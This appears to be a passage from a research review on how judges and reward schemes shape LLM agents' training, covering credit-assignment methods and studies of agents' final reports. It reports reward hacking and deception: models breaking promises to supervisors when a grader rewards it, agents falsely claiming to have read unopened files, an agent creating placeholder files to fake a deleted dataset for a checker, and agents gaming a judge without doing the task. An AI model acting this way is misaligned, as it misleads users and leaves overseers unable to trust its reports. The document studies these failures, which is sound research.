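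The first author of the 2024 paper replied that withholding the story was intentional, because human judges in earlier research had not seen all of it either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll answered that those judges had other aids. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are inflated. They reran only one of the settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

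The disputed setup is realistic for agents, because a judge that reads only the final report is missing evidence, just like a reward model that isn't given the story. The original result may have little bearing on well-designed training with human feedback and still describe what happens when a judge lacks the evidence. Even then the outcome is not certain, since the newer policy did not get worse in the last test.

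### Policies that respond to what the grader wants

In the exposure account, a policy happens to write a flawed pattern and training makes that pattern more common. A policy could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the judge rewards and producing it. It could then write a misleading report the first time it encountered a judge that rewards one.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by changing what models believe about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents said that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is

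gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and leadership does not − rate when leadership wants it and the grader does not

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader over its developers. The contrast is necessary because a model told only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that did not include safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The results were similar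 in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

The same trend appeared in tests of harmless coding style preferences. Across 14 tests, the late version followed the grader's preference more than earlier versions did, whether the opposing preference came from users, leadership or the law. The trend was clear in some tests and weak or uncertain in others. Preferences that did not involve the grader affected the late version's behaviour little more than they had affected earlier versions. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as the late version remembering the documents better, and concluded that none adequately explained the result.

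In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late version reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether the closing call contains the correct message and the tests pass. It then made the promise and broke it without telling the user.

None of the tests varied how much of an episode the grader reads, and the researchers planted the preferences. But if a policy of this kind came to believe that its judge reads only the final report, it might neglect the steps the judge cannot see, even if its training had never rewarded that. Low exposure at the start of training would then be less reassuring.

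### Long agent episodes

The closest experiment with agents is in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which trains them on single predictions. An agent predicts what it will observe after each action and gets a reward if the prediction matches the real observation. The researchers compared several ways of measuring the match, then tested the agents on complete tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text.

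Without training, the agent completed 13.0% of the tasks. Training it with a measure of how close each prediction was in meaning to the actual observation raised this to 32.6%. When a Qwen3 judge with 235 billion parameters marked each prediction right or wrong instead, the agent reached only 14.5%, and when the judge gave a score between 0 and 1, success fell to 3.6%. In one case, the agent predicted that going to a countertop would produce a description of what was on it. The actual observation listed apples, bread, knives and other items, but the judge gave the prediction full marks even though it named none of them.

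Here a judge's mistakes about single steps coincided with worse performance over whole episodes. Leaving out a filter for easy examples also reduced the small agent's success to 2.9%, so its training was fragile in other ways too. A stronger agent was barely affected on the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, where it scored 31.3% and 33.7% with the two kinds of judge and 31.9% without training.

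None of the training experiments found so far varies how heavily a judge weights the late steps of long agent episodes. Such an experiment could train copies of one agent on the same tasks, some with a judge that weights every step by its importance and others with a judge that gives extra weight to the ending. A program hidden from the agent would check the early steps. A third judge that gives extra weight to the opening would show whether any harm comes from overweighting the ending in particular or from uneven weighting in general.

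Without that experiment, the findings on false claims are the evidence that applies best to agents. Policies learned unsupported claims of success in the exposure study, self-praise in CHERRL and favourable self-assessments in the study of reasoning judges. An agent's final report is also a short text, and GRPO reinforces it in the same way. The speed of learning is harder to carry over to agents. With 64 episodes per step instead of 256, the invented confident closing would be rewarded about 4 times per step instead of 15, and a judge that reads tool results might accept it less often. The judge may also change during training. Hu and colleagues describe WebRL, which trains its judge on episodes from the current policy so that it keeps up with new behaviour, but they consider keeping judges reliable over long training an open problem.

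The evidence is weaker for the other half of the prediction, that agents will take less care over early steps. The CHERRL policies gave worse answers and the Llama policy stopped answering at all, but each wrote a single response, so none had an early tool call to neglect or a later step in which to cover it up. It is still an inference from the theory that an agent would stop checking the fare rules because only its closing message earns reward.

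## Experiments that spread the reward over the episode

If agents neglect early steps because every step gets the same score, and that score depends mostly on the ending, then crediting steps separately should make early mistakes rarer. Several research groups have changed how training spreads reward over an episode. They were trying to make agents complete more tasks rather than to study endings, but their comparisons show which changes help. Some of the changes redistribute credit among the steps, some add judgments of the steps to the score, and one improves the judge.

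Redistribution cannot recover information that the score never contained. In the three redistribution experiments below, a program checks the outcome, so their gains measure the harm from sharing one advantage across the whole episode, not the harm from a judge that gives the ending extra weight.

### Comparing steps across attempts

Attempts at the same task usually share some steps. *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merges two steps if the agent took the same action with the same result and the preceding three actions and observations were also the same. A merged step gets the average advantage of the attempts that contain it, and an unmerged step keeps the advantage of its own attempt.

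In one of their examples from ALFWorld, the simulated household, the agent had to heat a cup and put it in a cabinet. Every step in a successful attempt started with an advantage of 1.007. Walking to a stove burner also occurred in failed attempts, so averaging reduced its advantage to 0.008. Opening the cabinet with the heated cup occurred mainly in successful attempts and kept its advantage of 1.007. In the failed attempts, the advantage of walking to a second countertop rose from −1.854 to 0.138 because successful attempts included that step too. A pointless return to the first countertop stayed at −1.854.

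This method would not correct the misread fare rule in the booking example with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The misreading occurs in only one attempt, which was accepted, so it keeps its advantage of +1. If the correct readings in the other three attempts match, each gets the average of their advantages (+1, −1 and −1), which is −0.33.

Averaging also changes the update less than you would expect from these numbers. Under the shared advantage, the three correct readings contribute +1, −1 and −1, for a total of −1. After averaging, each contributes −0.33, for the same total. If merged steps have identical wording and full history, averaging doesn't change their combined effect on the policy, apart from limits on update size and adjustments for length. SALT's benefit must therefore come mostly from steps that match in recent context but differ in wording or earlier history.

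Adding SALT to GRPO raised success in ALFWorld from 81.8% to 85.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 77.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, success rose from 61.5% to 66.2% on the standard test but only from 36.3% to 36.8% on the harder one. The gain depended on how strictly steps had to match before SALT merged them. When Li and colleagues compared only the latest action and observation, SALT merged steps that were not equivalent and did worse than plain GRPO. When they required five such pairs to match, it merged so few steps that most of the gain disappeared. They measured task success but did not measure early mistakes or the quality of final reports.

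### Removing credit from error turns

An environment often signals a mistake directly, for example when a program crashes. In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) use these signals to train small agents that analyse satellite data by writing code. They count a turn (one action and the environment's response) as an error if the code crashes, a tool fails or the agent breaks a rule about format or procedure.

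A correct answer earns 10 points, minus 0.1 for each turn and 0.25 for each error. A wrong answer earns −1, plus up to 0.2 for finding the right tool categories, 0.25 for reading the right documentation and 1 for completing the intermediate data steps. The table applies these values to four invented attempts, although the researchers sampled twelve per task.

| Attempt | Reward | Shared advantage | Correction |
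|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10 turns, no errors | 9.0 | +1.07 | None |
| Correct, 12 turns, 2 errors | 8.3 | +0.92 | Error turns get 0 |
| Wrong, all tool categories found, half the documents and data steps done | −0.175 | −0.91 | None |
| Wrong, no progress | −1.0 | −1.09 | None |

Even though the reward penalizes errors, the shared advantage would reinforce the two error turns almost as strongly as the turns of the clean attempt. The correction sets the advantage of the error turns to zero and keeps the +0.92 for the turns that repaired the errors.

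A second rule avoids penalizing the agent for repairing its mistakes. Suppose all four attempts had succeeded, three with a reward of 9.0 and one, which contained errors, with 8.3. The attempt with errors would have an advantage of −1.73. Its error turns keep that penalty, but the turns after the last error get an advantage of zero.

With these corrections, a model with 4 billion parameters answered 65.9% of 176 test tasks correctly, compared with 63.1% without them, a difference of five tasks. The share of turns with errors fell from 7.7% to 6.1%. Plain GRPO, rewarded only for the final answer, reached 58.5%, with errors in 10.3% of turns. Its episodes were the shortest, averaging 11.7 turns against 12.8 for the full method, so shorter episodes did not indicate more careful work. Among the redistribution experiments, these error rates are the most direct evidence that separate credit reduces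 mistakes during an episode. However, Ouyang and colleagues did not separate early errors from late ones or examine the endings.

They had already applied a similar idea before reinforcement learning, when the agents learned by imitating recorded successes. When they kept the errors in the records but did not train the agent to reproduce them, the 4-billion-parameter model made errors in 31.6% of its turns, compared with 36.9% when it imitated everything. Training on flawless expert records led to errors in 57.4% of turns, more than the 45.8% before any training, apparently because agents need to see mistakes to learn how to recover from them.

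The method cannot remove credit from mistakes that the environment does not flag. Opening the fare rules for the wrong ticket class produces no error message, so that mistake would keep its full positive advantage if the booking were accepted.

### Crediting progress when it happens

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, run a task's acceptance checks after every turn instead of only at the end. Progress Φ is the share of checks that the current state passes, and a turn earns half the change in Φ. The attempt's total score is

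S = R + 0.5 × (final Φ − initial Φ)

where R is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Each turn's credit has two parts. One is the advantage of the whole attempt, computed from S as in GRPO. The other is the reward still to come from that turn onwards, minus the average of this quantity over all turns in the group.

In their worked example, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and disable two other alarms, for the gym and for work. One attempt does everything and another forgets the work alarm. A third only reads the alarm list and declares the task complete, and both of its turns get −1.44. The credits for the other two are:

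| Turn | Work alarm forgotten | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the alarm list | −0.69 | +1.96 |
| Move the wake-up alarm | −0.69 | +1.96 |
| Disable the gym alarm | −0.85 | +1.80 |
| Disable the work alarm | – | +1.63 |
| Declare completion | −1.02 | +1.46 |

Plain GRPO would give −0.58 to every turn of both failed attempts and +1.15 to every turn of the successful one. ProCredit distinguishes the failed attempt that was nearly complete from the one that did nothing. It also counters any bias towards the ending by giving the closing declaration the least credit in each attempt that made progress, because no progress remains to be made at that point.

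To test whether the credit or the score makes the difference, Ma and colleagues also trained agents on the same score S but gave every turn the same advantage. The table shows the percentage of standard AppWorld tasks completed by models of three sizes, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
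| GRPO, progress in the shared score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit, progress credited per turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit with a discount of 0.95 per turn | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

Adding progress to the shared score helped little or not at all, while crediting progress at the turn where it happened helped at every model size. This is strong evidence that the shared advantage wastes information, at least for the smallest model. For the larger models, the gains are close to the variation between runs. The researchers also reran SALT with a different definition of matching states, and this version beat plain GRPO in three of six comparisons and lost the other three.

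The last row supports the theoretical warning that discounting can teach agents to skip useful steps. In 92 to 94% of groups where every attempt succeeded, the discounted method gave the shortest attempt the highest average credit. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter agent's average number of turns fell from 31 to 24, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

All these results concern task completion. The experiments did not record whether final reports became more accurate. The progress measure also leaves out any check that already passes at the start of the task, such as a check that the customer has not paid any needless fees. A needless fee could still make the whole booking fail, but the turn that caused it would get no special penalty.

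### Averaging step labels into the score

Many tasks have no checks that a program could run after every turn. A judge can label the steps instead, as in Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, which trains agents that operate desktop software. The judge first turns the episode into a written timeline. It then looks up individual screenshots to answer specific questions, and finally scores the whole episode and assigns each step to one of nine classes. A step that completes part of the task earns +0.15, and an ordinary step earns 0. A wrong action that affects later steps or the final result earns −0.15. The reward is

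R = episode score + 2 × (average step score)

and every step of the episode gets the same advantage computed from R.

Suppose four attempts take ten steps each. Two get episode scores of 0.8 and each complete two parts of the task, but one of them takes a wrong action early on. The other two get 0.3, and each completes one part and takes one wrong action. The rewards are 0.86 for the high-scoring attempt without a mistake, 0.83 for the one with the early mistake, and 0.30 for each of the other two. The early wrong action lowers its attempt's reward by 0.03 but still gets an advantage of +0.94, compared with +1.05 for the steps of the attempt without a mistake. In a 100-step episode, it would lower the average term by only 0.003.

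Wan and colleagues also tried adding each step's own score to its reward before computing the advantages. In the example, this gives the wrong action an advantage of −0.20, as the theory calls for, instead of +0.94. In practice, it had no consistent benefit across six combinations of model and software, with changes in test success ranging from −10.0 to +10.3 percentage points.

The averaged version did better. On presentation software, one model succeeded in 38.8% of test attempts with the step labels and 33.6% without them. With a simple pass-or-fail verdict from the same judge, it succeeded in 35.9%, about three points less than with the labels. Repeated runs typically varied by about two points. Across all six combinations, SeekJudge's averaged reward raised test success by 3.3 points compared with the benchmark's own rule-based reward. The tests measured task success, not the accuracy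 of final reports.

Poor step labels are a likely reason separate credit worked with executable checks but not with this judge. On a benchmark that Wan and colleagues built from hard cases, their judge found only 33% of the steps that people marked as errors, and only 44.5% of the steps it flagged were errors. Averaging limits the harm from each wrong label but weakens the penalty for each real mistake. The two methods also calculate credit differently, so label quality may not be the only reason.

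### Labelling steps up to the first error

In a failed episode, the steps before the first mistake may have been good. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to read all the screenshots of an episode and identify the first wrong step. The steps before the error get a positive label, the error gets a negative label, and the later steps get no label. In a successful episode, every step gets a positive label unless the judge finds redundant steps. If it does, only the steps before the redundant ones get a positive label.

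For each step with a positive label, the policy proposes several actions in the same situation and earns reward for matching the labelled action. A separate term discourages actions with negative labels. If the judge noticed the misread fare rule at step 2 of a failed twelve-step booking, training would discourage step 2, and the polished ending would earn no reward. But if the judge accepted the booking, all twelve steps, including the misreading, would get positive labels.

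The quality of the judge is therefore crucial. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o's "success" verdicts on desktop tasks were right 46.3% of the time when it saw only the last screenshot and 74.6% of the time when it saw all of them. For the open model Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the extra screenshots lowered this figure from 41.5% to 26.8%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained as a judge reached 73.9% with all the screenshots.

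Penalizing the first error raised success in a code editor from 34.8% to 37.7%. The penalty helped at a weight of 0.2, but success fell to 31.9% at 0.3 and 23.1% at 0.8. Across five programs, the full method reached 32.2%, compared with 21.8% for each of two older methods that used the same judge's pass-or-fail verdicts. The full method also used a different learning algorithm, so the gain can't be attributed to the step labels alone. None of these tests measured whether agents became more careful early on or reported their results more honestly.

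### How step rewards can be exploited

A judge that reads more of an episode can still reward the wrong behaviour. Wan and colleagues compared three judges during training and also checked every episode against the benchmark's rules. The pass rate from CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots at once and returns a pass or fail, rose by 30.1 points over training, while the rule-based success rate rose by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. The rules make mistakes too, but the 25-point gap for CUAJudge strongly suggests that the agents learned to satisfy the judge without doing the tasks. The results do not show how they did this, though false claims and polished endings are two possibilities.

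A separate test shows one weakness of judges that read many screenshots together. The researchers gave a CUAJudge built on an 8-billion-parameter model the one screenshot needed to judge each episode, then added others from the same episode. As they added more, the share of its "success" verdicts that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images of the same size caused no such decline, so the problem was the competing content rather than the length of the input.

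Step labels also create new incentives. SeekJudge gives +0.05 for reversing an error and −0.15 for a wrong action with consequences, so an agent would not gain by making such an error on purpose and repairing it. It might gain by undoing finished work and completing it again, since the rubric could give −0.05 for the detour and another +0.15 for completing that part of the task. In a ten-step episode with two completed parts, this loop would raise the reward by about 0.007 if the judge counted the same achievement twice. Wan and colleagues report no such loops, and the gain is tiny, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents exploited this kind of bonus for regained progress in a grid world. ProCredit avoids the problem by subtracting exactly as much for losing a passed check as it adds for regaining it.

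### Learning a rubric from known outcomes

Developers can improve the judge's instructions instead of asking for more labels. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) start with episodes whose outcomes they know from the environment. A language model reads the judge's mistakes on these episodes and rewrites the judge's rubric, and the procedure keeps the versions that agree best with the real outcomes. The judge's parameters stay fixed. The finished rubric, which they call RubricForge, then scores new episodes without access to the environment.

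On customer-service tasks, a judge with 7 billion parameters had a false-positive rate of 0.173 with a generic rubric and 0.115 with the learned one. This is a drop of a third, though the paper describes it as roughly half as many false passes. The difference is three trajectories, which implies that false passes fell from nine to six among 52 failed trajectories. The learned rubric made no new errors on the other test trajectories, but a difference of three could easily be chance (p = 0.248). On a shopping benchmark, the learned rubric ranked the results slightly better but estimated their exact scores slightly worse.

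Quinn and colleagues did not change the endings to test whether polished confirmations had caused the false passes, nor did they report training an agent with the new rubric. Learning the rubric from outcomes also limits which errors it can help the judge catch. If the outcome label marks a booking as correct despite the needless fee, the procedure has no basis for adding a criterion about fare rules.

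### What an honest report earns

Spreading reward over the steps does not by itself reward honesty at the end. In ProCredit's alarm example, the agent that left the work alarm on gets −1.02 for declaring the task complete. It would get the same credit for reporting that the work alarm was still on, because the checks cover only the state of the phone. For the same reason, an agent that books the right flight and then falsely reports a refund would get full reward, as would one that describes the booking truthfully. SEAgent gives a fixed reward for finishing at the right moment, regardless of the content of the closing message.

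SeekJudge penalizes a false claim of completion by 0.15, but after averaging, this lowers the reward of a 15-step episode by only 0.02. The false-claim label also applies only if no earlier wrong action caused the failure. If a misread rule led the agent to book the wrong fare, the judge would label that action as wrong and would not apply the false-claim label to the report. The judge's instructions include a warning that a claim of success proves nothing, which should help the episode score, but the step label still misses a false report that follows an early mistake.

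A developer could reward honest admissions of failure directly. Suppose a judge gives 1 for a claim of success that it accepts, 0 for one that it rejects, and h for an honest admission of failure, with h between 0 and 1. If the judge accepts a share f of false claims, an agent that has failed gets more reward on average by admitting it when h is greater than f. The judge does not need to verify admissions, because an agent that has succeeded and can show it would lose reward by claiming to have failed. However, rewarding admissions also weakens the incentive to attempt the task. For an agent with a 20% chance of success, setting h to 0.4 reduces the average gain from trying, compared with giving up at once and admitting failure, from 0.20 to 0.12.

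GRPO changes this calculation for tasks that the agent cannot yet do. Suppose the agent fails all eight attempts in a group, admits failure in seven and claims success in one. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the false claim gets an advantage of +2.65 if the judge accepts it and −2.65 if the judge rejects it, whatever the size of h, the reward for admitting failure. On average, training then discourages the false claim only if the judge accepts fewer than half of such claims. Even a small reward for admitting failure therefore penalizes a rejected claim, which would go unpenalized if admissions earned nothing. But the reward would not make up for a judge that accepts most false claims. None of the training methods described here includes such a reward, so its effect on real agents remains a prediction.

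## Observations of how agents end their work

If training rewards a good ending more than careful early work, agents should learn to skip work and then report it as done. Researchers have looked for this pattern by comparing agents' reports with records of what they did. These comparisons show how common the pattern is but do not establish that a judge's scores caused it, because outsiders rarely know how developers scored the agents during training.

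### Claiming to have read unopened files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of 100 to 519 files. The five tasks in their test, OverclaimBench, include auditing the security of a billing service, vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next round of work. Each agent had to write a one-page brief and explain how it had scoped the review. The researchers did not disable any tools or withhold any files. Each collection also fit into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every commercial model they tested.

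To measure whether an agent had read a file, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. They counted a file as opened if a tool the agent called returned at least one of those lines. A search that returned one of the lines counted, but listing the file's name did not. This standard is generous, since an agent could meet it without reading most of the file.

A judge built on Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files and decided whether the agent had claimed a complete review, failed to mention the unopened files or admitted not opening them. The judge did not have to guess the agent's intent, because an agent that opens one proof and reports reading all 240 has made a false statement whether it meant to deceive, lost count or never checked. The researchers repeated each judgment eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed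 for 91% of the reports.

Across 1,140 episodes with twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened 67.9% of the time. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not mention the gap (27.5%). The last three columns below are percentages of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap unmentioned | Gap admitted |
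|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
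| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Gemini refused the three tasks that involved code, so its figures come from only 40 episodes.

In the planning task, Grok 4.6 reported that it had read all 210 work items, a total of 519 files, but it had opened only 106 of them. Claude Fable 5 made almost the same claim about the same files, and its claim was true. A judge that read only the final reports would have had no basis for scoring one above the other on thoroughness.

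Some misleading reports contain no false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. This was true, but the agent had not opened 85 of the modules, and compiling a file does not display its contents. A judge that looks only for contradictions between the report and the trajectory would miss this omission.

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The false claim was a sign of incomplete reading, not the cause of the missed defects. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% when any were missing. Agents that admitted a gap let their users know the review was incomplete, but they missed even more defects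 (76.8%), partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot.

In another 1,200 episodes, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which handle part of a task and report back to the main agent. Requiring them reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because fewer reviews had gaps to hide. However, misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8% of incomplete reviews, so requiring subagents did not make agents more likely to admit the gaps that remained.

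These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Reports in everyday coding

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied ordinary work using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents in public projects. From 500 randomly chosen sessions, they obtained 435 work reports and compared the claims in each with the conversation and tool records up to that point. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57.

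Unfaithful claims are a broader category than overclaims. They include statements that go beyond what the record establishes, even if nothing in it contradicts them. The reports can also come at any point in a conversation, so some are progress updates rather than final reports.

To find out what kinds of errors agents make, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

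| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but some controls on the page still had the old text fields. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause. |
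| Evidence from the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% | The agent edited one list of models and reported the change as part of a different card. |

These shares describe errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so errors that are harder to notice may be distributed differently.

In one case, a user wanted an agent to merge changes into a pull request, which is a proposal to add code to a project. The agent merged them, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried uploading under a different branch name, but the pull request did not change. It then found that it had been uploading to the project's main repository, while the pull request used code from a contributor's separate copy. It uploaded the merged code to that copy, and a final check showed that the conflicts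 were gone.

In another case, an agent uploaded a fix for a live service and told the user that production was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its result listed an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and that the new one had not started.

Both agents did real work and had real evidence of success, but that evidence did not support their final claims. The failures came when the agents delivered the work. Overclaims like these do not hide early mistakes, so the rate of unfaithful reports does not measure how often agents neglect the early work.

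A third case shows how an agent's choice of commands can limit what a judge learns. The agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later run, which found a formatting error, showed that this line can appear alongside error messages. Whatever the reason for the filter, it had the same effect as the command that discards error messages in Lang and colleagues' software-installation example. Even a judge that read the entire trajectory could not have seen any error the filter removed.

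### Correct results with violations along the way

A true report of a correct result can also follow bad work. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) defines a corrupt success as an episode in which the agent completes the task through violations that a company using the agent would have to reject. Its evaluation method covers four aspects of an episode:

- whether the agent achieved the result
- how much time and effort the agent used
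- whether it informed and served the user properly
- whether its actions followed the rules and its statements matched the data it had seen

A completed task counts as a corrupt success if the agent commits a serious violation under either of the last two headings. In tests of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral, success rates predicted reliability poorly, and rule compliance was unrelated to the other three aspects.

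Suppose the booking agent moves the flight correctly without first verifying the customer's identity. The booking record is right and the final report can be fully accurate, so a judge that sees only the record and the report would give full marks. The episode would also pass a check of the final state, which the false successes that Advani counted on tau2-bench and AppWorld would fail. Corrupt successes are evidence that good outcomes can hide bad steps, but not that the bad steps come early, because violations can happen at any point, including in the closing message.

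### Recreating deleted documents

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest example of an agent repairing appearances. The researchers trained small open models to carry out tasks by typing commands in a terminal, using programs that scored only the outcome of each episode. Training raised their 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 21% to 33%. A brief manual check of the trained model's test episodes found two clear cases of cheating.

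In the first case, the agent had to sort financial documents and extract the invoice amounts into a summary table. Partway through, it accidentally deleted the originals. It searched for them, found nothing and concluded in its reasoning that they were "truly gone". It recognized that it could not complete the task properly without them, then listed what it could still do: write a script that would have worked on the originals, create placeholder files so that the script would run, and produce the expected table from its earlier analysis.

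The agent reasoned that the evaluation "likely checks the final state" and decided to build that state by hand. It created placeholder files with the names of the lost documents and typed the values into the table. The program that checked the task scored the episode 0.

The deletion was a harmful mistake that the agent apparently could not undo, so the honest ending was to report the loss. The placeholders made the folder look intact, but the user would still have lost the documents. Unlike most of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench and SWE-chat, this case includes reasoning in which the agent said it wanted to satisfy the check it expected.

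In the second case, the agent had to break a cipher by analysing its output. Instead, it read the key from the cipher's internal data. In its reasoning, it called this cheating and wrote that it needed to fix it, but then decided that the instructions did not prohibit the shortcut. It submitted the solution, which also scored 0.

A program scored these episodes, so they don't show what a language-model judge would have accepted. A judge that saw only the folder and the table might have passed the first episode, while one that read the whole trajectory could have found the deletion and the agent's plan. Because this attempt scored 0, it would have received no reward in training.

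Earlier training may have rewarded similar shortcuts. A GPT-5.6 model reviewed the first version of the training tasks and judged that 76.4% of them had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution. Ivison and colleagues had the model repair the tasks before the final training run. Training on the repaired tasks instead of the originals raised success on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark, from 59.8% to 65.6%, probably because the agent could rely less on shortcuts. Some weak checks may have remained after the repair. The researchers looked for cheating only in the trained agent, so it is unclear whether it would have cheated before training.

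### Developers' own findings

Developers also test their own models for false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, the safety documents that Anthropic released with its Claude 5 models, called system cards, include scores for false completion claims. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, for example by taking actions nobody had requested, although this remained rare.

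OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks to test the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour. This figure covers misaligned behaviour in general, so the drop in false reports may be larger or smaller.

OpenAI has also tried to train models to report failure honestly. Smyth and colleagues write that the company traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. To reduce such claims, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came out after this change, still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete in OverclaimBench. Those reviews were possible to complete, so honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to tedious ones. Without a version of GPT-5.6 that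 lacked this training, there is no way to tell how much it helped.

### Does training favour the appearance of success?

OpenAI's explanation for o3 draws the most direct link between graders and false reports in a deployed model. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the problem is more general. He worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, hard-to-check tasks. The models often skipped the difficult parts and presented the result as finished, with long lists of completed work.

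In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, so that it could do other work while waiting, and to make it interruptible. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they covered had not changed. The model's report described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the program, the model answered that it had not.

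Greenblatt calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking and attributes it mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. Such grading may have rewarded models for leaving out the parts where a failure would be obvious and not mentioning that they had done so. If so, overselling should be most common where checking is hardest, which matches what Greenblatt saw. But these are one user's impressions from unusually ambitious tasks, and Greenblatt concedes that in many of the examples it is hard to tell misalignment from lack of ability.

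Yang and colleagues cite the case of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that researchers trained using a judge's scores to predict how tools would respond to an agent's actions. The model learned to add false assurances of success to the predicted responses, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

Other observers accept that training produces the overselling but doubt that the models are seeking approval. They think the overselling is a set of surface habits that once earned reward and now appear whether or not they help. A model that wanted to please its reader should stop overselling once the reader makes clear that it is unwelcome. The results of Greenblatt's attempts to stop it are consistent with habit. Opus 4.5 often ignored instructions to work thoroughly, so Greenblatt set up the software to let it stop only after it wrote a sentence confirming that it had completed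 a checklist. Sometimes the model wrote the sentence without completing the checklist.

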